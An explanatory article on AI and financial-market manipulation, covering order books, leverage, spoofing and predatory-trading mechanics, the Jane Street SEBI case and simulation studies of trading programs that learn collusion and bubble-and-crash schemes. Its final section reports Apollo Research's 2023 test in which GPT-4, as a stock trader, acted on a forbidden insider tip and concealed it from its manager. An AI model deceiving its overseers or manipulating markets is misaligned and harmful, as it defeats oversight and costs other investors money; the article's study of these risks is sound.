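# Financial-market manipulation by AI and whether markets recover from it

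## How markets and banks work, and the question about AI

Market manipulation means trading, placing orders or spreading information to create a false price or a false impression of demand. People have done it for about as long as exchanges have existed. Economists and central banks now ask whether an AI system could do it, whether the result could destabilise a whole market or a bank, and how long the damage would last. The answers depend on how markets and banks work, beginning with how an exchange arrives at a price.

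### The order book

An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), a research survey, cites an estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets use order books to match buyers with sellers. Here is an invented order book for a thinly traded share.

| Buyers will pay | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
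|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | $101 | 100 |
| $99 | 200 | $102 | 200 |
| $97 | 300 | $104 | 300 |
| $94 | 200 | $107 | 200 |
| $90 | 400 | $111 | 400 |

Nothing trades while the book looks like this, because the most any buyer will pay is $100 and the least any seller will accept is $101. Every entry is a limit order, meaning its owner has set the worst price they will accept and is waiting. A trade happens when somebody sends a market order, which takes the best available price at once.

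Suppose a fund sends a market order to sell 700 shares. The exchange matches it with the highest buy order first, then works down. The fund sells 100 shares at $100, 200 at $99, 300 at $97 and the last 100 at $94. It receives $68,300, or about $97.57 a share. The best remaining buy order is now at $94, so the next seller faces a price 6% lower, although nothing about the company has changed.

That 6% is the sale's price impact, meaning how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Liquidity is how much of an asset traders can buy or sell quickly without moving its price much. If every order in the table were ten times larger, the fund would have sold all 700 shares at $100 and the price would not have moved. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* models such markets mathematically and gives the general rule that a market order moves the price less when limit orders fill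 the book more densely.

Liquidity can also disappear without any trades. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) lists cancellations and market orders as the events that reduce it. If the buyers at $99 and $97 had canceled their orders just before the fund's sale, the same 700 shares would have brought in $64,800 and used up every buy order in the table, leaving the next seller with no buyer at any price.

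Many of the orders in a real order book come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and profit from the gap between the two prices. A market maker that placed both the $100 and the $101 orders earns $1 on each share it buys and resells. Gould and colleagues explain that it also risks holding shares it does not want and trading with people who know more than it does. When either risk grows, a market maker can widen the gap or cancel its orders, which reduces liquidity just when sellers need it.

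In 1985, the economist Albert Kyle divided liquidity into tightness, depth and resiliency. Tightness is the cost of buying and promptly reselling, and depth is the size of order needed to move the price by a given amount. Resiliency is how quickly prices recover from a random shock that carries no information. This is similar to recovery from manipulation, but a manipulator's sale is not random, and other traders cannot immediately tell whether the seller has private information.

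### Gaining from a fall, and investing with borrowed money

Most investors lose money when a price falls, but a trader with a short position gains. The usual way to take a short position is to borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back later to return to the lender. A trader who borrows 100 shares and sells them at $100 each receives $10,000. If the price then falls to $94, buying the shares back costs $9,400, and the trader keeps $600 minus the lender's fee. If the price rises to $111 instead, the trader loses $1,100 plus the fee. The potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

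Selling a futures contract gives the same exposure without borrowing shares. The contract binds two parties to trade something on a later date at a price they agree today, so a seller who agreed to $100 a share gains $6 a share if the market price on that date is $94. Exchanges list futures on entire share indices and on government bonds, so a trader can bet against a whole market with one contract. Short sales and short futures positions both profit from a fall whatever caused it, including the trader's own actions.

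Leverage is investing with borrowed money, which enlarges gains and losses. An investor with $10,000 who borrows another $40,000 can buy 500 of the shares at $100. After the fund's sale, the shares are worth $94 each, or $47,000 in total. The investor still owes $40,000, so their own stake has shrunk to $7,000, a 30% loss from a 6% fall in the price. Lenders protect themselves by requiring the stake to stay above some fraction of the holding's value, say 20%. The stake is now about 15%, so the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash at short notice, and an investor who doesn't have the cash must sell shares.

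To get back to 20%, the investor must sell roughly $12,000 of stock, or 128 shares. Buyers at $94 will take only 100 shares, so the last 28 sell at $90, which becomes the new price. The remaining shares are now worth $33,480, and the investor's stake in them is $5,400, or about 16%, so the lender makes another margin call. Unless new buyers arrive, each forced sale lowers the price enough to force another.

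Selling to reduce leverage moves very large markets too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites market intelligence that hedge funds (private investment funds, many of which borrow heavily) contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by cutting their leverage. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. The disruption barely spread, and British government bonds traded normally. The report warns that in a severe episode, such selling could also pass losses back to the banks that lend to the funds.

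### Banks and central banks

A bank is itself a leveraged investor, funded largely by depositors, many of whom may withdraw their money at any moment. It lends most of that money for years to home buyers and companies that need not repay early. Suppose a bank has $90 million in loans and $10 million in cash, with $92 million of the total supplied by depositors and $8 million, the bank's capital, by shareholders. On an ordinary day, withdrawals and new deposits roughly cancel out and the bank has plenty of cash. If depositors suddenly want $40 million, the bank has to sell loans quickly, which means accepting a poor price. Selling $40 million of loans at 75 cents on the dollar raises the missing $30 million, but the bank loses $10 million, which is more than its capital. It now owes the remaining depositors more than it owns, even though every borrower was paying on time. Depositors who see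 this coming have good reason to withdraw before the others, and when they all do so, there is a bank run.

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and, in most countries, sets its short-term interest rate. Commercial banks hold accounts there. Because a central bank creates the currency it lends, it cannot run out, so it can act as lender of last resort, lending to sound institutions that are short of cash when nobody else will. Many central banks also monitor the financial system as a whole. At the Bank of England, this is the responsibility of the Financial Policy Committee, which has published some of the most detailed official work on AI and financial stability.

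### How far AI systems trade on their own

Programs that trade by fixed rules are decades old. In busy markets, the firms that run them already use established AI techniques to improve their price predictions, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). An AI trading agent chooses and places trades itself, which few firms yet allow.

In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British finance, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, among firms that answered in full, 80% used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled and 46% had agents that could act within set limits. Only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. These figures cover every kind of business, including customer service.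 Fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying the Financial Times.

About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. They were also regulated British firms, so the survey gives little idea of what a hostile user might be running. In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability similarly said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026).

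### Accident, amplification, misuse and an AI's own action

Discussions of AI and financial crises often run together four things that differ in whether anybody intended the damage, and in who did.

Accidents come from faulty software or from people who trust software too much. A flaw in a model's data may lead a firm to underestimate its risks and hold too little money to cover its losses. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, worry more about misplaced confidence, because AI systems offer advice even when they have little relevant data. The typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, so past data contain few examples. A fault at one supplier can also affect many firms. In July 2024, a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and interrupted banking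 and payment services.

Trading programs can deepen a fall in prices even when each one works as its owner intended, because many of them respond to the fall by selling. The margin calls in the example above had the same effect. Danielsson and Uthemann give the crash of October 1987 as an example, when the best-known American share index fell about 23% in a day. Programs sold because prices were falling, and their sales pushed prices down further, though economists still argue over how much of the drop this explains. In the summer of 2007, a group of funds with similar trading models sold at the same time because none of the models accounted for the others. The flash crash of 2010, a very fast, deep fall in American share prices with a quick recovery, raised the same concern. Shared AI models or suppliers could make such simultaneous selling worse. 凤凰网 reports that three suppliers account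 for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed in the October survey.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause damage. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that market stress is highly profitable for those who know it is coming. They expect most malicious use to come from employees of financial firms who take care to stay within the law, and the rest from criminals, terrorists and hostile states. A trader needs to profit from the attack, while a state that wants disorder may be willing to lose money on it. The attack also doesn't have to involve trading. Breeden named AI's growing ability to break into computer systems as the most immediate worry for financial stability.

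In the case of an AI system's own action, the system works towards damage that no person chose. It needs neither malice nor consciousness to do so. In one version, described in the Bank of England's 2025 paper, a trading model might learn that it makes more money in periods of market stress and then act to make them more likely, without its manager intending it or even noticing. That model is still pursuing the profit its owner asked for. In a more extreme version, the system no longer shares its owner's aims at all, and a crash serves some purpose that nobody gave it.

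The Bank presented its version as a possibility for future, more autonomous models. Its November 2026 report is firmer that AI agents are hard to align (make them pursue what people intend) and to control, singly or in groups, and cites recent incidents as further illustration. The same agents could fall into several categories at once. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that month that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

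Deliberate destabilisation includes both people misusing AI and an AI system acting on its own. Accidents and amplification provide evidence about it. Nobody can crash a real exchange as an experiment, but past accidents show how far prices fell when liquidity vanished, how soon they recovered and who bore the losses. An attacker could also exploit amplification, since a modest sale that triggers other people's margin calls does more damage than the attacker could afford to cause alone.

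Accidents are not a reliable guide to deliberate attacks, though. An attacker can wait until the order book is thin or investors are already frightened, and can strike again after the market recovers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be good at that sort of timing. But an attack, unlike an accident, requires someone to build a position and place orders without being caught.

### Two opposed arguments

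According to the resilience argument, an attack on finance does little lasting harm because bargain hunters bring prices back to what assets are worth, and exchanges, central banks and governments step in where bargain hunters do not.

According to the incentive argument, dependable recovery and rescue make an attack on finance more rewarding, because the attacker can plan around them. For instance, it could buy near the bottom of a fall that it caused, or leave the public to cover its losses.

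## What market manipulation is and when it pays

A market manipulator wants the price to move, or wants other traders to see demand or supply that isn't really there. The fund that sold 700 shares in the earlier example pushed the price down by 6%, but it wasn't manipulating the market, because it wanted cash and would have preferred to sell without moving the price.

In 2018, India's Supreme Court defined market manipulation as a deliberate attempt to interfere with a free and fair market, so its definition requires intent. The definition appears in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), which contains the full order from SEBI, the country's market regulator.

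Informed trading, ordinary speculation and honest mistakes can all look like manipulation. An informed trader might study a company, conclude that its $100 shares are worth $90, and sell. The sale pushes the price towards $90, and if the research was good, the price stays there. The trader profits from being right, and everyone else gets a more accurate price. (Trading on confidential information is usually a crime, but it isn't manipulation, because it doesn't make the price false.) A speculator may have no special knowledge and guess that the price will fall. An honest mistake, such as typing an extra zero into a sell order, can make the price as false as manipulation can, but the seller didn't intend it and usually loses money.

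A useful test is whether the trade would still make sense if it had no effect on the price. It would make even more sense for the informed trader and the speculator, since they could sell everything at $100. It would be pointless for someone whose only aim is to push the price down. The test is hard to apply because an exchange records what people traded but not why, and many laws against manipulation require proof of intent.

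### Actions, information, trades and orders

In *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992), the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale distinguished three kinds of manipulation.

Action-based manipulation changes what an asset is worth, or seems to be worth. In Allen and Gale's example, from around 1900, managers of the American Steel and Wire Company sold its shares short and then closed its mills. The price fell on the news, and the managers bought the shares back at the lower price and reopened the mills. Someone who shorted a bank's shares and then broke into its computers would be doing much the same thing.

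Information-based manipulation relies on false news or rumors. For example, a promoter buys shares in a worthless company, tells the public that the company has found gold, and sells the shares to people who believe the story.

Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling. It is the hardest kind to police, because an investigator has no false statement to find, nor any action such as closing a mill. It is also the hardest to explain, because sensible investors ought to ignore a purchase by someone who has no new information. Allen and Gale proved that it can still make money if other investors think the manipulator might be well informed. These investors cannot tell a buyer who has good news from one who is pretending to, so the price rises when either one buys.

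Another kind, order-based manipulation, misleads people with orders that never trade, and electronic exchanges have made it easy. Its best-known form is spoofing, in which a trader places orders, intending to cancel them, to make others misread supply or demand. In the order book shown earlier, buyers had orders for 1,200 shares at $100 and below, and sellers had orders for 1,200 shares at $101 and above. A spoofer who owns 100 shares and wants more than $100 for them could do the following.

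1. The spoofer places a genuine order to sell 100 shares at $101.50.
2. It then places an order to buy 5,000 shares at $99. The genuine buyer at $100 is ahead of it in the book, so a small sale would not reach it.
3. Buyers now seem to want 6,200 shares, while sellers offer only 1,300. Traders and programs that predict prices from this balance expect a rise and hurry to buy. They take the 100 shares at $101, then the spoofer's 100 shares at $101.50.
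4. The spoofer cancels the order for 5,000 shares.

The spoofer has sold its shares for $1.50 more each than the best buyer was offering a moment earlier. It can then buy them back cheaply by doing the reverse, placing a small genuine order to buy and a large false order to sell. Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing, used large false sell orders in American index futures.

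Canceling an order is not suspicious in itself, since market makers do it constantly as prices change. But market makers are willing to let their orders trade, while a spoofer hopes that its large order won't. The spoofer's risk is that a big seller arrives before step 4 and forces it to buy up to 5,000 shares it doesn't want.

### Why selling and buying back is not enough

The simplest way to manipulate a price downwards is to sell a lot of shares and buy them back after the fall. Suppose that every million shares sold lowers the price by $1, and every million bought raises it by $1. A trader sells 2 million shares, taking the price from $100 to $98, and receives $99 a share on average. Buying them back returns the price to $100 and costs $99 a share on average. The trader makes no profit on the shares and loses money after paying fees.

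The result depends on what other people do between the sale and the purchase.

| What others do in between | Price when the trader starts to buy back | Average price the trader pays | Result before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $98 | $99 | $0 |
| Sell 3 million shares | $95 | $96 | Gain of $6 million |
| Buy 1 million shares | $99 | $100 | Loss of $2 million |

In the general case behind the table, the price starts at P, each share traded moves it by λ, the trader sells Q shares, and followers then sell F. The trader's average selling price is P − λQ/2. After the followers have sold, the price is P − λQ − λF, and buying back the Q shares costs an average of P − λF − λQ/2 per share. The λQ/2 terms cancel, so the trader gains λF per share, or λQF in total. The trader's own effect on the price therefore adds nothing to the profit unless it causes others to sell. If others buy instead,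 F is negative and the trader loses money.

Real price impact is less regular than this. If buying moved the price only half as much as selling did, the trader would buy back between $98 and $99 and gain $1 million even with no followers. But a trader can't know this in advance, and would lose money if buying moved the price more than selling did.

A manipulator who wants a dependable profit needs followers, forced sellers or a linked bet in another market. The followers may be investors who suspect that a large seller knows something, as in Allen and Gale's model, or positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, regardless of why prices moved. Spoofing and false news are both ways to recruit followers without first selling millions of shares.

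### Forced sellers

An investor who has borrowed heavily may have no choice but to sell when the price falls, because the fall can bring a margin call. In *Predatory Trading* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen studied traders who exploit or trigger other people's forced sales. In their model, when one large trader has to sell, others sell too and buy back later. The price falls further than it would from the forced sale alone, then partly recovers. Because the traders with the money to buy are selling instead, the market is least liquid when the distressed trader most needs liquidity.

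The numbers from the table also fit this case. Suppose a fund has bought 3 million of the shares with borrowed money, and its lender will force it to sell them all if the price falls to $98. The predator sells 2 million shares, which takes the price to $98. The fund then has to sell its 3 million shares, which takes the price to $95, and the predator buys back at an average of $96 for a gain of $6 million.

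The fund receives $96.50 a share on average. Without the predator, it would not have had to sell at all. If it had needed to sell for some other reason, with no predator selling ahead of it, it would have sold at prices between $100 and $97, for an average of $98.50. The fund therefore loses an extra $2 a share on 3 million shares, or $6 million, which is exactly what the predator gained.

In this example, the predator's own purchases bring the price back from $95 to $97. The price recovers the other $3 only if new buyers appear, and meanwhile the lower price may trigger margin calls on other investors. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that such a crisis can spread to other traders and markets, and that a trader can profit from starting one.

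A predatory trader needs to know or guess which investors could be forced out of their positions and at what price, but does not have to mislead anybody. For that reason, the law treats the tactic unevenly. Traders often sell legally because they expect another investor to be forced out, but selling in order to force that investor out looks much more like manipulation, even though the trades may be identical.

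### A linked bet

The trader can also profit through a separate contract tied to the share price. Suppose that before selling any shares, the trader takes a short position in a contract that covers 20 million shares and pays $1 per share for every dollar the price is below $100 at noon. Just before noon, the trader sells 2 million shares and pushes the price to $98, so the contract pays $40 million. Bargain hunters then buy 1 million shares, and the trader has to buy back at an average of $100. The trader loses $2 million on the shares, as in the last row of the table, but still makes $38 million overall.

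No one followed the trader or was short of cash, and the price recovered fully, ending at $101, higher than it started. The recovery didn't help whoever had taken the other side of the contract, because the contract had already paid out.

The scheme works only if the contract pays according to a price the trader can afford to move, and if the trader can build a large position in the contract without moving that price in the wrong direction. Both are easiest when the market for the contract is much more liquid than the market for the shares. This is common, because futures and options let people make large bets with little money.

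### The Jane Street case

On July 3, 2025, India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused the American trading firm Jane Street of running a scheme of this kind. Jane Street trades with its own money, largely through automated systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm had made $4.3 billion in trading gains in India in a little over two years.

The case concerns options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. A call option gives its holder the right to buy at a set price, and a put option gives the right to sell at a set price. A trader who expects the index to fall can buy puts or sell calls. On the day an option expires, its value depends on where the index closes, and the index depends on the prices of the 12 shares.

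SEBI looked most closely at January 17, 2024, when a set of these options expired. It converted the options into the amount of shares that would carry the same risk, and found that trading in the options was 353 times as large as trading in the shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the biggest bank shares. Many of the option traders accepted the index level as given, although trading in the much smaller share market set it.

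The index had opened about 3% lower that morning, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. According to SEBI's order, Jane Street spent the morning buying bank shares and futures on them, which supported the index and so made puts cheaper and calls more expensive, while it also bought puts and sold calls. After 11:49 it sold nearly all the shares and futures it had bought, and more, pushing the index down before the options expired. The dollar amounts below use the exchange rate of July 2025.

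| Jane Street's trading on January 17, 2024, according to SEBI | Rupees | Dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures bought in the morning | 43.7 billion | $515 million |
| Bet on a fall, built up through options | 321 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Loss on the shares and futures | 0.6 billion | $7 million |
| Gain on the options | 7.3 billion | $87 million |

The gain was about 12 times the loss. SEBI alleged the same pattern on 14 other days. Across all 15 days, it calculated gains of 39.1 billion rupees on the options and losses of 2 billion on the shares and futures.

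SEBI alleged that on six other days the firm used a simpler tactic called marking the close, in which a trader with a large options position trades heavily late in the day to move the closing index in its favor. Three of those days were in May 2025 and involved a broader index, the Nifty 50. The exchange had warned the firm about its trading three months earlier.

SEBI impounded the alleged gains from all 21 days, which totaled 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million at the time). It did not deduct the losses, which it regarded as the cost of carrying out the scheme. It also barred the firm from the Indian market until the firm deposited the money. SEBI issued this interim order before hearing the firm's defense or finishing its investigation. The alleged gains up to March 2025 were about an eighth of the firm's Indian profits in the period SEBI examined, and SEBI had yet to investigate the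 other days.

Jane Street told its staff that it had been doing "basic index arbitrage" (Tiwari and Modak, *Jane Street calls Sebi order 'fundamentally mistaken' over allegations*), which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. There was a gap to exploit when trading opened on January 17, because option prices implied an index more than 500 points, or 1.1%, above the level implied by share prices, according to *More than arb*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net.

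An arbitrageur would have bought the bank shares and sold the index through options, as Jane Street did, and would have had good reason to sell the shares that afternoon, because the options expired the same day. Arbitrage and hedging often lose money on one side and make it on the other, yet SEBI treated the losses on the shares and futures as evidence that those trades had no honest purpose.

The sizes of the trades are harder for the firm to explain. Arbitrage needs roughly equal amounts on the two sides, but the options bet was 7.3 times as large as the purchases of shares and futures, so most of it was a bet that the index would fall. A source told Risk.net that the firm was running parallel strategies, which the article suggests may have led to the allegations. SEBI accepts that arbitrage, hedging and betting on a fall are all legitimate. The dispute is over whether Jane Street expected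 the fall for independent reasons or used its share trades to cause it.

SEBI's evidence that Jane Street moved the index is mixed. SEBI measured how much each trade's price differed from the previous trade's and added up the differences. By this count, Jane Street's purchases that morning raised the index by about 49,000 points, and everyone else's trades lowered it by slightly more. The index opened at about 46,600 points, so the first figure can't be how much lower it would have been without the firm. It does show that Jane Street was an impatient buyer that often paid more than the last price.

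Jane Street's share of trading, which was 15 to 25% of the morning's total in nearly all of the bank shares, is better evidence. In the first eight minutes, the index rose about 600 points while the firm bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures in the six largest banks. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since the market had just opened sharply lower and option prices already implied a higher index.

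Jane Street is challenging SEBI before the Securities Appellate Tribunal. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported in October that the firm's lawyer told the tribunal the shares had moved up or down regardless of its trading and had risen when it sold. Professional traders also disagreed about the case. In *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims*, also on Risk.net, market makers tended to side with SEBI, bankers tended to accept the arbitrage explanation, and most wanted more details.

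Jane Street also argues that the authorities had already cleared it. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports that the firm told the tribunal in September 2026 about two earlier reports that found no evidence of manipulation, one by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later. Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes January 17 and most of the other days on which SEBI later alleged the morning-and-afternoon pattern. If the firm has described the reports correctly, officials with access to trading records looked at much of the same activity and reached different conclusions.

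No one has yet ruled on whether the trading was manipulation. Jane Street deposited the money and SEBI lifted the ban, but by early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. The hearings that autumn were about Jane Street's request for detailed order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that those identities were irrelevant, because it did not accuse the firm of colluding with anyone, and that the matter was still under investigation. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported that the tribunal finished hearing these arguments on October 21 and put off its decision. On December 9, a one-sentence report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *印度法院允许简街公司查阅部分印度证券交易委员会（SEBI）文件* (2026), stated that an Indian court had allowed the firm to see some of SEBI's documents.

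SEBI has since similarly accused much less prominent traders. In September 2026 it alleged that two related entities had used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). They allegedly targeted smaller, less liquid shares, which take far less money to move than an index of the country's biggest banks.

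## Whether AI traders learn or choose to manipulate

The Jane Street dispute is about what the firm's traders intended. If an AI trading agent had placed the same orders, perhaps nobody would have intended to manipulate the market. Owners ask such agents for profit, and an agent can manipulate a market without being told to. It might learn to do so in training because manipulation earned more. An agent that runs on a language model might instead decide to manipulate while it is trading, after weighing the rules against the profit. Economists have studied learned manipulation much more closely, mainly by letting simple programs trade in simulated markets.

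### A table of expected profits

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. A common form is Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognize, called a state, and a column for every action it can take. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that state. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

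new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just made + ρ × best entry in the next state's row)

The number α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and ρ sets how much future profit counts compared with profit today.

Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95, the entry for a large order is 1,000, and the best entry in the next row is also 1,000. If the order earns 50, the term in brackets is 50 + 950 = 1,000 and the entry doesn't change. If the order loses 200, the term is 750 and the entry drops to 997.5.

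The program usually takes the action with the highest entry in the current row. Occasionally it tries one at random, but less often as training goes on. If a smaller order had an entry of 998, that one loss of 200 would make the program switch to it. The program would then seldom place the large order, so that order's entry, lowered by bad luck, would have little chance of being corrected.

### Two traders that stop competing

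Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning programs into a market based on a model by the economist Albert Kyle. A new asset trades in each round, and only the two programs know exactly what it is worth. A noise trader buys or sells at random. A group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker, who sees the programs' and the noise trader's orders only as a combined total, sets the price. It tries to avoid both being left with a large holding and setting a price far from the asset's value.

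Each program chooses one of 15 order sizes based on the current value, the previous value and the previous price. With 10 possible values and 31 price levels, its table has 46,500 entries, one for each combination of inputs and order size. The programs cannot communicate.

The economists compared the programs' profits with those of two competing traders and of a perfect cartel. An invented example shows the difference. An asset is worth $12 more than its starting price, each million shares bought raises the price by $1, and everyone in a round pays the final price.

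| | Shares each trader buys | Rise in price | Gain for each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 million | $8 | $16 million |
| Both hold back, as a cartel | 3 million | $6 | $18 million |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 3 million; 4.5 million | $7.50 | $13.5 million; $20.25 million |

The cartel earns 12.5% more than the competitors, but each member could earn even more by cheating. People who run a cartel therefore normally need to make an agreement and watch each other.

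Dou and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. In a market with little random trading, the programs' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, roughly 10% more than they would have earned if they had competed.

They did this with a price-trigger strategy. Both programs traded cautiously as long as the previous price was close to what cautious trading would have produced. After a bigger price move, they traded aggressively, which reduced profits for both, and then returned to trading cautiously.

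To check this, the economists ran three tests. First, they added an unexpected order to the market. Neither program reacted when the order was 0.25% of the size of a program's usual order, but when it was 2.5% or more, both traded aggressively in the next round and somewhat aggressively in the one after. Second, they forced one program to cheat for a single round. It gained at the other's expense, and then both traded aggressively and lost profit. Third, they trained programs that could not see the previous price, and the extra profit fell to zero. The third test is the most convincing because it removes the only way one program could detect the other's cheating.

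A program can reach this strategy by updating a table of numbers that contains nothing about partners or threats. Early in training, when both programs mostly act at random, large orders have the highest entries in every state. As the random trials fade, both programs place large orders, prices move a lot, and profits are poor, so the entries for states that follow a big price move become low. A large order placed after a small price move leads into one of those poor states, so its entry also falls. Eventually it drops below the entry for a small order, and the programs begin to trade cautiously whenever the last price move was small.

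In a second market, the noise trader's orders were typically a thousand times larger. A program could now learn almost nothing from the previous price about what the other program had done, so a price trigger could not work. The programs still earned more than competitors would have, because of what the economists call "artificial stupidity". Large orders lose the most when random trading goes against them, so a program can abandon them after some bad luck and rarely return to them, as in the example of the entry that fell to 997.5. Both programs ended up trading cautiously. When the economists forced one to cheat, the other did not respond.

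Collusion is a loose term for this second result, which comes from two traders having the same flaw. The result is also fragile, since most of the extra profit disappeared when both programs used the smallest α in the experiments, which makes learning slower but more accurate. A program that learned accurately could also exploit a partner that didn't, which gives a trading firm a good reason to improve its software. Dou and colleagues reply that programs that could choose their own α tended to settle on the less accurate settings, because a race to improve would leave them all with less profit. But that depends on every firm choosing not to improve its software, including firms that have not yet entered the market.

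The economists varied the number of trading programs from two to nine, with opposite effects in the two markets. In the quiet market, profits moved closer to the competitive level once there were four or more programs, as one would expect of a cartel, but in the noisy market they moved closer to the cartel level.

Each of the two programs made an average profit of about 54 units in both markets. In the quiet market, nearly all of this came from the investors who ignored news, who lost about 108. In the noisy market, those investors lost 88 and the noise trader lost 20. Competing programs with the same information would have made about 49 each, so collusion caused around a tenth of the other participants' losses.

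None of this is manipulation in the sense used so far. A manipulator wants to move the price away from what the asset is worth, while these programs profited by moving it too little towards that value. This made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. However, *Deep Learning to Trade* (Sangiorgi, 2025) cites evidence that machine learning has made share prices more informative.

### Pumping up a price and winding it down

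The same three economists then gave their programs the ability to plan. The earlier programs only reacted to past results, while a planning program estimates how today's trade will change the situations it faces later. The market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) also contains positive-feedback traders and arbitrageurs with a limited ability to push prices back.

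Where positive-feedback trading was strong, the programs learned to trade in the same direction until the price overshot the asset's value, and then to close their positions together. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein gives an example in which an asset's value rises first. The programs buy, positive-feedback traders buy because the price is rising, and the programs sell to them as the price returns to the asset's value.

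An example with invented numbers shows how trading programs can profit from positive-feedback traders. Good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $103. Two programs buy 1.5 million shares each at an average of $101.50, and the price reaches $103. Positive-feedback traders then buy 2 million shares, raising the price to $105. The programs sell all 3 million of their shares at an average of $103.50, which leaves the price at $102 and gives them a combined gain of $6 million. Without the positive-feedback traders, they could have kept the shares, worth $103 each, and gained $4.5 million.

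This is harder to coordinate than trading cautiously. With the price at $105, each program has an incentive to sell first, because the first to sell its 1.5 million shares gets $104.25 on average and the second gets $102.75. A plan that suited both programs at the start no longer suits either once the bubble exists, a problem economists call time inconsistency. According to Dou, it is also difficult to punish a program that departs from the plan if no large bubble forms. The programs overcame both obstacles by combining several price triggers, again without communicating.

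The programs can also run the scheme downwards by selling together, letting positive-feedback traders push the price below the asset's value, and then buying back. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) described the reversal of an upward bubble as crash-like.

The planning experiment does involve manipulation, and it fits the rule from the last section that traders don't profit from moving a price unless others follow. It also shows that the tactic should fail when few people chase price movements or when arbitrageurs have plenty of money, because there is then little to exploit. In Goldstein's example, followers lose money to the programs, and the price is wrong for a while before it returns to the asset's value. The experiment includes no companies that need to raise money and no banks, so it can't show whether such a swing would do lasting harm.

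### Agents that found manipulation by themselves

Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman studied benchmarks in 2021 by training a single reinforcement-learning agent. A benchmark is a published price, calculated from trades, that determines what other contracts pay, much as the closing index did for Jane Street's options. The researchers gave the agent a holding outside the market whose value depended on the benchmark. The agent learned the linked-bet strategy of trading at a loss to move the benchmark, because the outside holding gained more than the trades lost. But the researchers had supplied the holding and rewarded the agent for the combined profit, so the agent only had to discover how to use the holding.

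In a 2020 experiment, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to search for profitable trading strategies, and nothing in the design referred to manipulation. The algorithm starts with many random strategies, keeps the most profitable, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. It nevertheless settled on a strategy that made money by moving the price with its own orders. It could find this strategy because it trained in a simulated market where prices reacted to its orders, as they would in a real market. A program trained only on past prices couldn't have found it, because nothing the program did would have changed those prices.

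In 2025, David Byrd gave a trading agent a language model that wrote posts on a social media feed that the other simulated traders read. The agent learned to increase its profit by adjusting how positive or negative the posts were. It combined manipulation through trading with manipulation through information, which Allen and Gale treated separately.

The three experiments show that a program can manipulate a market without anyone designing it to. But in all three, manipulation was possible and profitable, and nobody punished it. An effective learning method should find such a strategy, so the results show little about how often real markets allow one.

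### Language models that break the rules

An agent built on a language model doesn't need millions of trials to discover a tactic, because the text it trained on already describes market manipulation and the laws against it. The agent may or may not use that knowledge.

In an early test in 2023, Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems for deception, set up OpenAI's GPT-4 as a stock trader at an invented firm. The manager told it that trading on confidential information was forbidden and that the firm was in trouble and needed a good result. A colleague then passed on a confidential tip about a coming merger. In most runs, the model bought the shares. When it reported to the manager, it usually left out the tip and gave another reason for the trade, although nobody had asked it to lie.

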